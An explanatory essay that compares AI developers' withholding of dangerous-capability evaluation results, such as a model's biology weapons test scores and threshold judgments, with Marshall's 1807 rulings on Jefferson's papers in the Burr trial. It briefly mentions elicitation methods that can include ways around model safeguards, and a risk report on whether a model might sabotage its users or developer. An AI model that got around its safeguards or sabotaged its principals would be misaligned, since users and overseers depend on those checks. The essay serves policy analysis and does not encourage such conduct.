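# Marshall's Burr subpoena rulings and AI developers that withhold dangerous-capability findings from regulators

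## What developers test for and what it means to withhold a result

Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Before releasing a model, they run dangerous-capability evaluations, which test whether it could do, or help a person do, something that causes severe harm, such as building a biological weapon or breaking into critical computer systems. Developers publish some of what they learn and withhold the rest, sometimes because publishing it would be dangerous. Some governments now require developers to disclose part of this material. A developer that refuses on grounds of danger raises a question like the one Chief Justice John Marshall faced in 1807 at the trial of former vice president Aaron Burr, when he had to decide whether a court could demand papers from President Thomas Jefferson that might be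 unsafe to reveal.

### One model's biology results

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, dated September 1, shows what an evaluation involves. A system card is the report a developer publishes alongside a new model. Anthropic tested the model against two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the first, CB-1, if it can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain a known type of weapon and use it. It reaches the second, CB-2, if it can replace the few world-leading specialists a well-funded team would otherwise need to develop a new type.

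Some of the tests were automated. Mythos 5.1 scored 0.58 on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of virology questions that include images, while human experts averaged 0.221. It scored 0.81 and 0.87 on two longer tasks that required it to design the whole process of acquiring a pathogen. Anthropic regards anything above 0.80 as notable. The model did worse at designing DNA fragments that would evade gene-synthesis companies' screening, meeting all five grading criteria for one of ten pathogens.

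In other tests, specialists in biological and chemical defence worked with the model on catastrophic scenarios and rated its help from 0 to 4. The biologists' median rating was 2, which on Anthropic's scale means the model saves an expert meaningful time. Two chemists thought it comparable to a knowledgeable expert, and a third gave it 0. Nobody gave it a 4, the rating for a world-leading expert. Anthropic treated the model as having reached CB-1 as a precaution. It concluded that the model had not reached CB-2, citing weak original ideas, poor strategic judgment and errors that only an expert would catch.

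A result of this kind has four parts. The headline score is the 0.58. The threshold judgment is the decision that the model counts as CB-1 and falls short of CB-2. The test tasks are the questions and assignments, with the answers that graders mark against. The elicitation method is whatever the testers did to get the model to perform at its best. For several of the biology tests, Anthropic used an earlier "helpful-only" version of Mythos 5.1, which it had not trained to refuse harmful requests, because refusals would make the model score below its ability. The human testers generally had that version too, with web search and research tools attached.

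### Why tasks and methods are riskier to release

An attacker gains little from the score or the judgment, because neither contains any biological information. Someone who reads that Mythos 5.1 scored 0.58 learns that the model is good at virology, and perhaps which company's product to try first.

Publishing the tasks themselves can be dangerous, since a test of real weapons work has to include some of that work. A published assignment in pathogen acquisition would show which steps matter, and the grading key would show how to get them right. Bricman (2023) observed in *Hashmarks* that ordinary open benchmarks are poorly suited to subjects like bioterrorism because their makers publish the correct answers in readable form. He proposed publishing the answers only after passing them through a cryptographic hash, a one-way scrambling that lets a tester check a guess without revealing the solution.

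Developers more often keep the worst material private or leave it out. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), an assessment under Meta's risk framework, describes private evaluations of workflows that correspond directly to harmful biological agents or to deliberate stand-ins for them. The chemistry test in the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) excludes information too sensitive for public release. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), many researchers substitute harmless procedures, such as culturing low-risk bacteria, partly because a study of weapons work could itself break national security law or the weapons conventions. Tasks that are safer to publish tend to reveal less about the danger that prompted the test. The Beam developers concede, for example, that a high score on their chemistry test does not by itself demonstrate an ability to make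 chemical weapons.

But not every secret task is dangerous. Anthropic also tested Mythos 5.1 on RNA sequences and on the shells of a harmless virus that gene therapists use. The sequences for both tests are unpublished because, Anthropic says, they might otherwise have appeared in a model's training data, which would spoil the measurement. A regulator told only that "the tasks are confidential" could not know whether the reason was this or a fear of terrorism.

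Elicitation methods are dangerous in a different way. A full record of the prompts, tools and additional training that got the most out of a model is a set of instructions for doing it again, and it may include ways around the model's safeguards. Much depends on the level of detail. That testers used a helpful-only version is harmless to know, because outsiders do not have that version. A working prompt that defeats the safeguards on the public model is something else. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry association of frontier developers, drew the line in about this place for biology tests. Its *Preliminary Reporting Tiers* (2025) puts key high-level findings and scores on public benchmarks in a public tier. In-depth methods and a general account of how testers enhanced the model go to trusted networks, and specific vulnerabilities and private datasets stay private. The Frontier Model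 Forum also wants developers to publish one example question from each benchmark, with hazardous details redacted, such as the name of the virus. (Redaction is the removal of passages from a document that its holder otherwise discloses.)

Anyone who wants to check the first two parts of a result needs the last two. In *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk of developing bioweapons?*, Epoch AI found that benchmarks were the only biology evaluations in developers' reports whose results outsiders could clearly interpret, because example questions were usually available. For the other evaluations, outsiders had too little information to know what the measured performance corresponded to.

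The threshold judgment is even harder to check, because no formula connects it to the scores. Mythos 5.1 more than doubled the experts' average in virology, and Anthropic still judged it short of CB-2. That may well be right, since inventing a weapon takes much more than knowing virology. When the company released a successor in November (*Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*, 2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz agreed with its decision but complained that he could not tell what higher score would have changed the judgment (*Fable and Mythos 5.2*, 2026).

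Outside reviewers of the September card reached a similar position in *Review of the CB risk determination*. They thought Anthropic was probably right about CB-2 on the public evidence, and noted that the judgment relied on perhaps fewer than ten experts. They also suspected that one test, an RNA task, had underrated the model. The model was limited to two hours of tool use and one million tokens (the units of text a model processes), while human participants had two to three hours. Comparing costs, the reviewers estimated that the humans had received two to ten times the resources. They could raise this objection only because Anthropic had published the time limit and token allowance, which are useful to critics but not to terrorists. A claim that "the method" is too dangerous to disclose is therefore usually too broad, because only some of the details are dangerous and a person has to read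 the method to identify them.

### Withholding from whom, and on what ground

To withhold a result is to refuse it to a particular audience, and it matters which one. The public includes rival companies and would-be attackers, and nobody can take back a document once it is public. A regulator, a government body with power over the developer, can keep what it reads confidential and can act on it. A legislature also has a claim to know, since it writes the rules, but its members work in public and have political reasons to publicise what they find. In 2026 the Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US House of Representatives, sent Anthropic a letter listing questions that the company had not fully answered about security incidents. Among other things, the letter asked for the task prompts given to the models, which belong to the riskier half of a result. A court seeks a document because a particular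 case depends on it, and by default the opposing side sees whatever the judge relies on.

Developers and governments give three main grounds for refusing to disclose results. A public-safety claim is that disclosure would endanger people. A national-security claim concerns the defence of the state and usually belongs to the government. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that data on AI and weapons are often classified, particularly data on use by states. A developer that tests alongside a government agency may hold information it has no right to share. Trade secrecy protects the developer's commercial advantage.

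A developer can make more than one of these claims about a single document, and the reason it gives for a redaction may be inaccurate or incomplete. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, read the full text of an Anthropic report on whether a model might sabotage its users or its developer. In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR counted five redactions in the public version, four of which Anthropic had attributed to intellectual property and one to public safety. METR broadly accepted these reasons, but said that one of the four passages was commercially sensitive rather than intellectual property, and that the safety redaction also protected Anthropic's own operational security. A claim of trade secrecy can also cover much of the important evidence. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic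 redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that it could help other developers move faster.

The grounds for withholding a result weaken at different rates as the audience narrows. A public-safety claim is a prediction that someone will read the document and use it to hurt people. That is easy to believe if the document is public, but if only a few officials bound to secrecy receive it, the claim also depends on those officials leaking it, hackers stealing it, or some other law forcing its publication. Any of these can happen. A single office that held every developer's most alarming results would be an attractive target for a foreign intelligence service, and a developer might reasonably ask how the office stores its files before sending anything. But that objection is about the regulator's security rather than virology, and the regulator can answer it and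 often fix the problem. The trade-secrecy argument weakens in much the same way, because a regulator that keeps a secret does not give it to competitors. The national-security argument may weaken less, since the officials may lack the clearance to read classified material.

In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic explained that it cannot publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would be useful to malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive. Instead, it gives outside evaluators deep access to its information. If a private nonprofit evaluator can read material too dangerous for the public, danger to the public cannot by itself justify keeping the same material from a regulator with comparable security. There may be other reasons, since a developer chooses its evaluators but not its regulator, and an evaluator cannot fine it.

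### How a court gets at a document

The later history involves a few legal terms. A subpoena is a court order that compels a person to testify or produce evidence, and a *subpoena duces tecum* (Latin for "bring with you") orders the recipient to bring a specified document. The recipient's formal answer, called the return, either produces the document or states why not. One possible reason is privilege, a legal right to withhold something the recipient would otherwise have to produce, such as conversations between lawyer and client. The US government also has the state secrets privilege, which keeps evidence out of court where disclosure would harm national security.

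A judge who doubts a claim of privilege can read the document privately before ruling, which lawyers call *in camera* review (Latin for "in chambers"). A proceeding is *ex parte* when only one side is present or informed, as when a judge discusses a secret file with the government's lawyers while the opposing lawyers wait outside. The two often go together, but a judge can also hear both sides argue about a document that only the judge has read. Besides ordering or refusing full disclosure, the judge can order redaction or a substitution, which is a summary or admission given in place of the sensitive document. The judge can also issue a protective order, which lets the other side see the material but limits who may read it and how they may use it.

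A regulator can demand test results without first going to court. A judge normally gets involved only after the developer has refused and either the regulator or the developer sues.

### Who decides

Somebody has to decide whether a claimed danger is real, and there are three candidates. The first is the holder of the information, here a frontier developer. It knows its model better than anyone and understands what an attacker could do with a given prompt, but it also has the most to lose from an embarrassing result. The second is the regulator asking for the information. It cannot weigh the danger of a document it has not read, and once it has read the document, the dispute is largely over. It also has reasons to want more information than it needs.

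The remaining candidate is a neutral third party who reads the material and rules on the claim. METR has come close to this role. In the sabotage review, it asked whether Anthropic's stated reasons for each redaction held up, whether the redactions fairly balanced the company's interests against the public's, and whether any of the redacted text bore on METR's own disagreements with the report. It concluded that each disclosure would have harmed Anthropic somewhat without much improving public understanding, though it thought some information in one passage could safely be released. But METR was commenting on decisions Anthropic had already made, and it had no power to reverse them. Not every subject gets such a review. In biology, where public-safety claims are most believable, the reviewers of the September card found no sign that any third party had checked the Mythos 5.1 judgment before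 release.

Unlike METR, a judge can order a developer to produce a document. But few judges could tell whether a paragraph on viral assembly would help a terrorist, and a judge who hears only from the developer may simply believe it. When a frontier developer tells a regulator that a dangerous-capability result is too dangerous to hand over, should a judge read the material in private and decide whether that is true? Marshall ruled twice on the equivalent question in 1807. In June he held that a court could subpoena the president's papers and would itself consider any danger to public safety before they were disclosed, but in September he gave the president's own judgment of that danger far more weight.

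## The Burr subpoena rulings of June and September 1807

Burr's career in national politics effectively ended in 1804, when he killed Alexander Hamilton in a duel while still Jefferson's vice president. By late 1806 he was gathering men, boats and supplies along the Ohio River for an armed expedition to the south-west. His aim is still uncertain. He may have planned to attack Spanish Mexico. *The Aaron Burr Treason Trial* (Hobson, 2006) describes another possibility, that this plan was a cover for starting a revolution in the western states and founding a separate empire.

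Federal prosecutors charged Burr with treason, punishable by death, for levying war against the United States, and with a misdemeanour for mounting a military expedition against Spain, with which the country was at peace. The case went to the federal circuit court in Richmond, Virginia. Supreme Court justices then also presided over trials, and Marshall, a distant cousin and political opponent of Jefferson, sat in Richmond alongside a district judge who made no recorded comment. Marshall therefore issued the two rulings on the president's papers as a trial judge, not on behalf of the Supreme Court.

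### Two letters from General Wilkinson

The prosecution depended on James Wilkinson, an army general and governor of the Louisiana Territory. He had been Burr's associate and had corresponded with him in cipher, but he lost his nerve in October 1806 and turned informer. On October 21 he wrote to Jefferson about Burr's approaches to him, and he wrote again on November 12. Jefferson relied on the October letter in a January 1807 message to Congress, which the website Famous Trials reprints. In it he called Burr's guilt "placed beyond question", five months before the Richmond grand jury indicted Burr.

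On June 9, while that grand jury was sitting, Burr asked the court to order Jefferson to produce the October letter with its enclosures, Jefferson's reply to it, and the orders the army and navy had issued about Burr. He wanted to use the letter to expose any difference between Wilkinson's testimony and what the general had told Jefferson. Burr's lawyers insisted on the original because they expected Wilkinson to disown a copy.

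The orders also mattered because Burr said that the navy had instructed its officers to destroy his person and his property, and his lawyers argued that he was entitled to resist such an illegal order. In a letter of December 20, 1806, the navy secretary told the commander at New Orleans to intercept Burr's boats and "if necessary, to destroy" them, a milder order than the one Burr described.

George Hay, the US attorney leading the prosecution, at first promised to get the papers without a subpoena. When John Wickham, a defence lawyer, asked for the original letter, Hay took the request as a slur on the government's honesty and withdrew his promise. He renewed it after Wickham explained himself. Marshall then asked whether Hay accepted that the court had the right to subpoena the president's papers. Hay did not, and the lawyers argued the point into a third day.

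### The June ruling

At the June hearing, reported as *United States v. Burr* (Circuit Court, D. Virginia), Hay and his colleagues argued for the prosecution that Burr had no right to a subpoena before the grand jury indicted him, and that he could get certified copies by applying to the government departments. They also said that Wilkinson's letter was private and might contain state secrets "which could not be divulged without endangering the national safety". They objected, too, that Burr had sworn only that the papers "may be material" to his defence, when he should have sworn that they were.

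On secrecy, the defence replied that Jefferson could raise any danger in his return, and that the court should not presume a danger he had not claimed. Wickham went further, saying that once the return was before the court, the judges could "judge of the cause assigned" (quoted by the historian Garry Wills in The New York Review of Books, 1974).

Marshall ruled on June 13, holding first that Burr did not have to wait for an indictment to seek a subpoena. He reasoned that an accused person has to prepare before the trial starts, and that a right to examine witnesses requires some means of making them attend. He cited the settled practice of Virginia, the Sixth Amendment right to "compulsory process for obtaining witnesses", and a federal statute that allowed such process to anyone "accused or indicted" of a capital crime.

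Hay had conceded that a court could summon Jefferson to testify, but not that it could order him to bring documents. Marshall found no exception for presidents in the Constitution or the statute. The law of evidence exempted the king of England, because lawyers thought it beneath his dignity to appear under a court's order. Marshall gave two reasons for not extending that exemption to a president. English law held that the king could do no wrong, whereas Congress can impeach a president and remove him. A king also inherits his crown and can never be a subject, while a president comes "from the mass of the people" and returns to it when his term ends. Marshall thought a state governor was the better comparison, and nobody had ever doubted that a court could summon a governor.

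Marshall held that a president's duties could excuse him from obeying a subpoena but did not prevent a court from issuing one, and most of the ruling depends on that distinction. He wrote that the demands on a president's time were "not unremitting", and that if they kept him away on a particular day, he could say so in the return. The court would protect the president from harassment after the subpoena was issued. Marshall also remarked that a president and a private citizen might differ as to the court's "power to compel the same obedience", but he did not explain the difference. The June ruling thus gave Burr his subpoena without settling what the court could do if Jefferson ignored it.

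Marshall concluded that if a court could summon a president to testify, it could also order him to produce a document. He wrote that whether a document could be used as evidence depended on what it was, "not on the character of the person who holds it".

He then took up the objections to producing the October letter. The prosecution called it immaterial. Marshall replied that a party may always answer a witness with what that witness said earlier on the same subject. The party has to obtain the earlier statement in advance, since by the time the witness has testified it is too late to go looking. Burr could not say exactly how the letter would help him when he did not yet know what Wilkinson would say on the stand, so it was enough to swear that it might. Prosecutors had cited a ruling by the late Judge Paterson that demanded more detail from defendants. Marshall distinguished it on the ground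 that those defendants had also wanted their trial postponed, and a postponement needs a stronger showing than a subpoena does. (In September a postponement was exactly what Burr would ask for.)

A copy would not be enough either, because Burr would have to prove that Wilkinson wrote the letter, and only the original could show his handwriting. Marshall also gave little weight to the letter being confidential. He reasoned that if Wilkinson had told Jefferson the same things in person, Jefferson could not have refused to repeat whatever was essential to the defence, and that putting them on paper gave them "no additional sanctity".

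Marshall was much more guarded about state secrets. He agreed that there was some material a court would not require anyone to produce, but he would "very reluctantly deny" that a man on trial for his life should have the benefit of it, in some form, if it was really essential to his defence. What a court should do with such material was "a delicate question", and he hoped that nobody in the country would ever need to discuss it. The question did not arise yet, because nothing before the court showed that the letter contained anything "the disclosure of which would endanger the public safety". If it did, "the fact may appear before the disclosure is made". Anything that was imprudent to disclose, that the executive wished to keep back, and that was not "immediately and essentially applicable" to the case would be suppressed. The court would consider all of this when the subpoena was returned.

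Marshall settled only the easier question, ruling that dangerous passages would stay secret if they did not matter to the defence. He left open what would happen to dangerous passages that did matter. He also said that "the fact may appear" without specifying who would decide whether a passage was dangerous. The return goes to a court, which suggests that the court would decide, as Wickham had proposed. But a return could consist of the president's bare word, his reasons, or the letter itself for the judge to read, and Marshall did not say which would be enough.

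Marshall treated the other papers even more loosely. Jefferson's reply to Wilkinson probably discussed relations with Spain, and Marshall said it ought not to be disclosed if it was inessential and its disclosure would be "unpleasant to the executive", which is a much lower standard than danger. Anything in the military orders that public safety required the government to conceal would, again, "appear upon the return".

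### Jefferson's answers

Hay had written to Jefferson as soon as Burr made his request. He hoped the papers would come quickly, because withholding them would give Burr a "pretext for clamor", according to Albert Beveridge's biography of Marshall. Jefferson replied on June 12, the day before the ruling, and Hay read the reply in court on June 16.

Jefferson reserved the right to decide, "independently of all other authority", which of his papers the public interest allowed him to communicate, "and to whom". Within that limit, he would voluntarily supply whatever justice required. He had given the October letter to the attorney general in March and assumed that Hay now had it. Since he could not remember everything in it, he asked Hay to exercise that discretion for him and withhold any parts "not directly material for the purposes of justice". Delegating the decision was practical because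 Jefferson was in Washington and Hay was in Richmond, but Hay lost the argument in September because of a similar delegation.

He objected to the request for military orders as too broad. He wrote that granting it would amount to "the laying open of the whole executive books" and that Burr should name any particular order he had in mind.

After the subpoena reached him, Jefferson wrote again on June 17. He offered to testify by deposition in Washington but would not travel to Richmond, because courts in the western territories might summon him too, and obeying them all would leave the country without an executive. He was firmer than before about papers, writing that every nation had found that some executive business must be known only to the executive, who had to be "the sole judge" of what the public interest would allow him to publish. He pointed out that the House of Representatives had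 accepted this in January, when it asked him for information about the conspiracy but exempted whatever he thought the public welfare required him to withhold. Three days later, responding to Marshall's ruling in *To George Hay Washington, June 20, 1807*, he wrote that the question was *coram non judice*, meaning outside the court's jurisdiction.

The president and the chief justice thus held incompatible views, but they never had to resolve the conflict. Hobson explains that Jefferson had the requested papers sent to the prosecutor while maintaining that he did so voluntarily, and that he never acknowledged that the court could compel him. He also did not claim that anything in the October letter was dangerous. Hay admitted in September that he had searched for the original letter without success. Marshall refused to accept a copy unless the prosecution proved that the original was lost,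 and Burr eventually settled for an authenticated copy.

### Hay's offers and the "secret tribunal"

The grand jury indicted Burr on both charges on June 24. The trial jury acquitted him of treason on September 1, after Marshall excluded most of the prosecution's evidence. The misdemeanour charge remained, and on September 3 Burr asked for Wilkinson's second letter, dated November 12.

Hay had the letter with him. According to the report of the September hearings, also titled *United States v. Burr* (Circuit Court, D. Virginia), he was willing to produce it but thought some of it should not become public. He proposed giving it in confidence to the clerk of the court, who would copy the parts that concerned the case. The defence demanded the whole letter. Hay then offered to let three of Burr's lawyers, Botts, Wickham and Randolph, read all of it, relying on their honour not to reveal anything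 improper. If they disagreed with him about which passages were confidential, the court would decide.

Luther Martin, one of the defence lawyers, objected to this as a "secret tribunal". He said counsel had a right to hear the letters in public, and his colleagues joined him in refusing to inspect anything that Burr could not inspect too. Marshall said he saw no real difficulty. If parts of the letters were confidential, it would be very wrong to examine them in public, and otherwise they should be read aloud. This did not settle how anyone would find out which parts were confidential.

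Wills regards the refusal as a tactic and a retreat from what the defence had said in June. He argues that Burr did not want the letter and hoped the prosecution would fail to produce it, so that the case would lapse. The tactical motive is plausible, but the charge of inconsistency is weaker. In June, Martin had told Marshall that the court could read the letter and "withhold from the public any secrets which ought not to be disclosed", whereas in September Hay was proposing to withhold them from Burr himself. If only Burr's lawyers could read the letter, they could not ask him what it meant or whether it was true, and he knew more about his dealings with Wilkinson than any of them did.

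The argument resumed on September 4. Burr said Jefferson was in contempt of court for not producing the letter, but that he would rather not pursue the matter. He also suspected that the prosecution had shown the whole letter to the grand jury and used it against him, which Hay could neither confirm nor deny. Hay said he could not submit two passages to public inspection. The court issued a subpoena to Hay, and he made his return immediately. He tendered a copy of the letter without the parts he considered immaterial, explaining that the president had delegated his constitutional discretion to him. He was willing to have the court check his opinion "by submitting the original letter to its inspection".

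This was an offer of *in camera* review from the side that wanted secrecy. Hay said the omitted passages gave Wilkinson's opinion of "certain persons", and argued that no lawyer could properly have questioned Wilkinson about it in court. The passages sound indiscreet, but nothing in Hay's description suggests that they were dangerous.

Burr would not accept part of a letter. His lawyer Benjamin Botts asked the court to postpone the trial until the prosecution produced the whole letter. Botts could have asked the court to arrest Hay for disobeying the subpoena, but he said that doing so would give him great pain.

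### The September ruling

Marshall gave his opinion the same day, with visible reluctance. He suspected that the missing passages mattered much less than the lawyers thought, and that producing them would do more than anything else to end the suspicion.

Marshall began with the rule for civil cases, in which either side could require the other to produce relevant papers, and a plaintiff who disobeyed such an order could lose the case. The rule did not cover criminal trials, but he thought that courts should treat an accused person at least as generously. In his view, withholding a paper that had any relation to the case required very strong reasons. The prosecution complained that Burr had not identified the passages he needed. Marshall asked how Burr could do so "while the letter itself is withheld". Even a passage that never mentioned Burr might help him, for instance by showing that a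 witness had previously told the story differently.

Nobody disputed that a court could subpoena a president and require him to produce papers, but Marshall would not go as far as Burr's lawyers wanted. He said a president might have "sufficient motives for declining to produce a particular paper", and that these might be strong enough to restrain the court from enforcing its order. He reasoned that people write to a president privately because of his public position, and often about public business, so even a private letter may be something like an official paper. A court should therefore not force such a letter into public view on weak grounds, and "much reliance must be placed on the declaration of the president".

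Marshall said that he could not lay down a precise general rule for how much a court should rely on the president's reasons for withholding a letter. He suggested that a court should perhaps treat those reasons as conclusive unless the defence could show that the letter was "absolutely necessary". If the president objected, the court would go no further without an affidavit that clearly showed the paper to be "essential to the justice of the case". Both tests are much harder to meet than the earlier one, which Burr met by swearing that the letter might be material.

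They are also hard to meet without reading the letter, as Marshall had just pointed out. He could have read it himself, and Hay had invited him to do so that day, but he neither accepted the invitation nor mentioned it in his opinion. He said that neither the court nor the prosecutor could know how Burr intended to use the letter, so arguments about whether the missing parts were material could carry no weight if they were based on what those parts supposedly contained. That is a reason to doubt that a private reading would have helped. A judge can often see that a passage is indiscreet or dangerous, but he may not recognise the sentence that contradicts a witness unless the defence has told him what to look for.

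Marshall did not have to apply the harder tests, because Jefferson had not objected. Jefferson had sent the letter to Hay and left the matter to Hay's discretion, and as far as Marshall could tell, he had no objection to producing the whole letter if Hay had none. The reasons for secrecy were all Hay's, and Marshall held that they were not enough. Whether the president should withhold the letter "must be decided by himself, not by another for him". The president "is himself the judge" of the reasons on either side, and the court had to respect their operation "on his mind, not on the mind of others". If Jefferson had marked certain parts and stated his judgment that the public interest required their secrecy, "all proper respect would have been paid to it".

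Marshall did not explain this rule against delegation at length. A president who has to give his own reasons must at least look at the document and put his name to the claim, and he can see consequences across the whole government that a prosecutor in Richmond cannot. Still, Marshall's language greatly favours a president who gives his reasons personally. "All proper respect" may mean something less than obedience, but the passage suggests that Marshall would rarely overrule a reasoned personal refusal.

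Marshall had no such refusal before him, so Burr's affidavit was enough. He ordered "that the paper be produced, or the cause be continued", meaning postponed. If the letter was produced, Burr would be allowed to see it, but the court would forbid anyone to copy it for public exhibition or use it for anything beyond the case. If the lawyers had to debate the sensitive passages in open court, Marshall could direct those taking notes to leave that part out. He left for later the question of whether the jury would see the letter. The order dealt with each audience separately, much as a modern protective order does.

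### The certificate and the end of the case

Hay first said he would consult Wilkinson and, if the general agreed, produce the letter on Marshall's terms. By the next day he no longer felt at liberty to hand the letter to Burr, and he sent a messenger to Jefferson at Monticello, his Virginia estate, for instructions. The prosecution was anxious to avoid a postponement because almost all of its witnesses were in Richmond and it might never assemble them again.

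In his covering letter, which Wills quoted in The New York Review of Books, Hay reported that Marshall "seemed to think that any return" from the president himself would be sufficient. Hay expected the prosecutions to fail and thought it would be well to drop them, but Jefferson wanted them to continue. Jefferson answered on September 7 that he was unwilling to take "any notice of the subpoena", since doing so might set a precedent for a proceeding he considered preposterous. With this reply he sent what Marshall had asked for, a redacted copy of the subpoenaed letter and his own certificate that the omitted parts were immaterial.

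Hay presented both documents on September 9. Marshall said he did not know whether the court needed to hear the certificate. One of Burr's lawyers wanted to hear it, so Hay read it aloud, and nobody pursued the matter. The trial began the same day. On September 15, after Marshall had again excluded much of the prosecution's evidence, the jury acquitted Burr in twenty minutes.

The letter came up again in late September, at a hearing on Hay's request to send Burr for trial in another district. The defence learned there that Wilkinson had kept a copy and tried to get it from him. Marshall would not order Wilkinson to hand over passages that Jefferson had been unwilling to disclose. Jefferson had certified that they had no bearing on the prosecution, so Marshall wanted "sufficient evidence of their being relevant" before ordering anyone to produce them. When Martin claimed to know from a leak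 what the grand jury had read in the letter, Marshall suggested that Martin's source might also be able to tell him how it was relevant.

But Marshall allowed Burr to suppose that the omitted passages said whatever his lawyers alleged, and to rely on them "as if they were actually produced". He added that at a full trial he might "perhaps think myself bound to continue the cause" because of the missing parts, despite the certificate. Jefferson could keep the passages secret, but doing so might weaken or delay the prosecution. On October 20 Marshall refused to commit Burr for treason and sent him for trial in Ohio on the misdemeanour, and the government then let the case drop.

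### What *Burr* stands for

Lawyers and historians have drawn quite different rules from these events. A common summary is that the court decides how to handle sensitive documents. *Compulsory Process in United States v. Burr (C.C.Va., 1807)*, a textbook note for students from Oxford University Press, says Marshall declared that the court would determine whether the letter contained state secrets. Hobson's history for the Federal Judicial Center, the research arm of the US courts, similarly says that the president could not cite national security to withhold documents that might be material to the accused, and that the court would keep anything sensitive confidential.

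The June opinion partly supports this. Marshall held that a claim of secrecy was no reason to refuse the subpoena, and that the court would consider secrecy once the return came in. But he did not say that the court would make its own finding of danger, and he expressly declined to say what would happen if a dangerous paper was essential to the defence. More importantly, neither ruling resolved a contested public-safety claim by the president, although Marshall asserted a court's power to demand the papers and consider such a claim. In June Jefferson had not claimed that the October letter was dangerous. In September he had claimed nothing about the November letter when Marshall ruled, and the certificate he then supplied relied on some remarks about individuals being immaterial.

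Others read the case as leaving the decision to the president, provided that he makes it in person. The modern Westlaw edition of the September opinion has editors' headnotes to this effect, including one that the president "alone may decide" whether it is proper to withhold parts of a letter. Jefferson's biographer Dumas Malone took a more moderate view, that Marshall had recognised "a degree of executive privilege" by accepting the redacted copy without comment. President Nixon went much further in 1973, while resisting demands for his White House tapes. He told reporters that Jefferson had refused Marshall's subpoena and that the court had accepted a summary of the letter. Jefferson actually sent the letter itself with passages removed, rather than a summary, so the defence had Wilkinson's own words for the rest.

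The headnotes accurately summarize one paragraph of the September opinion but omit the rest. Marshall said that the president was the judge of his own reasons for withholding a paper, but also that a court might insist on one that the defence absolutely needed. Later that month he was still prepared to hear argument that the missing passages were relevant.

Wills rejected the idea that Marshall had granted the president a privilege. He argued that the omitted passages were protected because of their content. They had to be both immaterial to the case and sensitive, and any passage that was both would have been protected whoever held it. A judge can assess whether evidence is material, but he has no particular knowledge of what would harm the country, so Marshall asked the official who did. On this view, Jefferson's certificate was the evidence of an expert witness. The argument explains well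 why a local prosecutor could not vouch for the passages. It is harder to reconcile with Marshall's statement that the court must respect the operation of the reasons on the president's own mind, because courts often disbelieve expert witnesses and do not usually call an expert the judge of the question on which he testifies.

Wills and Malone also disagreed about whom the second subpoena addressed. Earlier scholars, including Henry Adams and Edward Corwin, had written that Jefferson defied the court. Malone thought that the court had sent Jefferson subpoenas in both June and September, and that Jefferson had substantially complied. Wills argued in May 1974 that the September subpoena went to Hay alone. The shorthand reports of the trial describe a subpoena to Hay and mention no new one to the president. Hay told Jefferson that "a subpoena was served on me yesterday" and enclosed one with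 his letter. Jefferson sent it back, which makes sense if it was Hay's. Malone had found an undated draft order for a subpoena to the president, but it also named the heads of departments who might have the papers, and by September everyone knew that Hay had the November letter.

Malone replied that July. He granted that Wills "may well be right" about the address but thought it unimportant, because the issue was how Jefferson answered a demand for a presidential document. Wills conceded in turn that a word he had reported as indecipherable in Hay's letter was an abbreviation of "subpoena", though he thought it referred to the one served on Hay.

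Marshall's opinion is confusing on this point, but on balance it supports Wills. Marshall mentioned a subpoena to the president for the November letter and dated Burr's affidavit to after the treason acquittal on September 1, which might suggest a new subpoena that week. But he also said that Jefferson had sent the letter to Hay in response to that subpoena. Hay already had the letter on September 3, and a messenger needed about four days to reach Monticello and return, so Marshall must have meant the June subpoena.

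Wills went further and argued, less convincingly, that because no fresh order bound Jefferson in September, there was nothing for a privilege to excuse, and the redacted copy was simply his side of a compromise the judge had suggested. But an order did exist, and Burr chose not to enforce it. Marshall described the letter as one the court had already ordered the president to produce, and Burr had accused Jefferson of contempt over it. The address does show that Adams and Corwin were wrong to see open defiance, because Jefferson gave Marshall almost exactly the kind of answer the September opinion had invited.

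On another reading, the judge weighs the defendant's need for a paper against the reasons for secrecy. This reading has good support in the September opinion, where the president's reasons count heavily but give way to absolute necessity, and the Supreme Court took a similar approach when it relied on *Burr* against Nixon in 1974. But Marshall never did the weighing. He did not read the passages, he had no statement of what harm they might do, and he described the harder tests in a paragraph introduced with "perhaps".

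The law professor Akhil Reed Amar thinks this approach gets the case backwards. In *Nixon's Shadow*, Amar (1999) argues that Marshall let Jefferson choose between convicting Burr and keeping the letter secret. In Amar's view, if Jefferson had insisted on confidentiality, Marshall would never have tried to force him to hand over the letter. Marshall would have dismissed the prosecution and let Burr go, because the government cannot prosecute someone while suppressing evidence of his innocence, and no law required it to prosecute Burr.

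Amar infers that the case would have been dismissed, though Marshall spoke only of postponement. But a postponement would probably have ended the case, because it would have been hard to bring the witnesses back, and Marshall had compared the prosecution to a civil plaintiff who loses for failing to produce a document. His remarks in late September also support Amar's reading. However, he also wrote of conditions on which a court could insist on a president's letter, which implies that compulsion was possible. An advantage of Amar's reading is that the judge need not decide whether the letter is dangerous, or even open it. But it works only because the government had brought the case and could drop it, which someone merely resisting a demand for documents cannot do.

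## Judges and executive secrecy claims from 1942 to 1974

Families of men killed in military accidents brought the question Marshall left open back to the courts in 1942 and 1953, when they sought documents about the causes. In both cases the government formally objected on grounds of national defence, which Jefferson never did.

### The minister's objection in England

The experimental submarine HMS *Thetis* sank during trials in June 1939. Relatives of the dead sued the builders, Cammell Laird, and asked for documents about the vessel. The Admiralty, the department that ran the navy, claimed Crown privilege, the English term for the government's right to keep evidence out of court. The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, ruled on the claim in April 1942, while the country was at war. It held in *Duncan v Cammell, Laird and Company Limited (Discovery)* that courts had to accept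 a minister's objection if he made it in proper form.

Viscount Simon, who gave the leading opinion, recognised two grounds for objecting to disclosure. A document's contents might be harmful, for instance to national defence or diplomacy, or the document might belong to a class that had to stay secret for the public service to work properly. Arvind and Stirton (2021), in *Legitimacy and the courts*, explain that the class ground was about candour, since officials might write less frankly if they expected litigants to read their papers. In most claims on this ground, the document was harmless.

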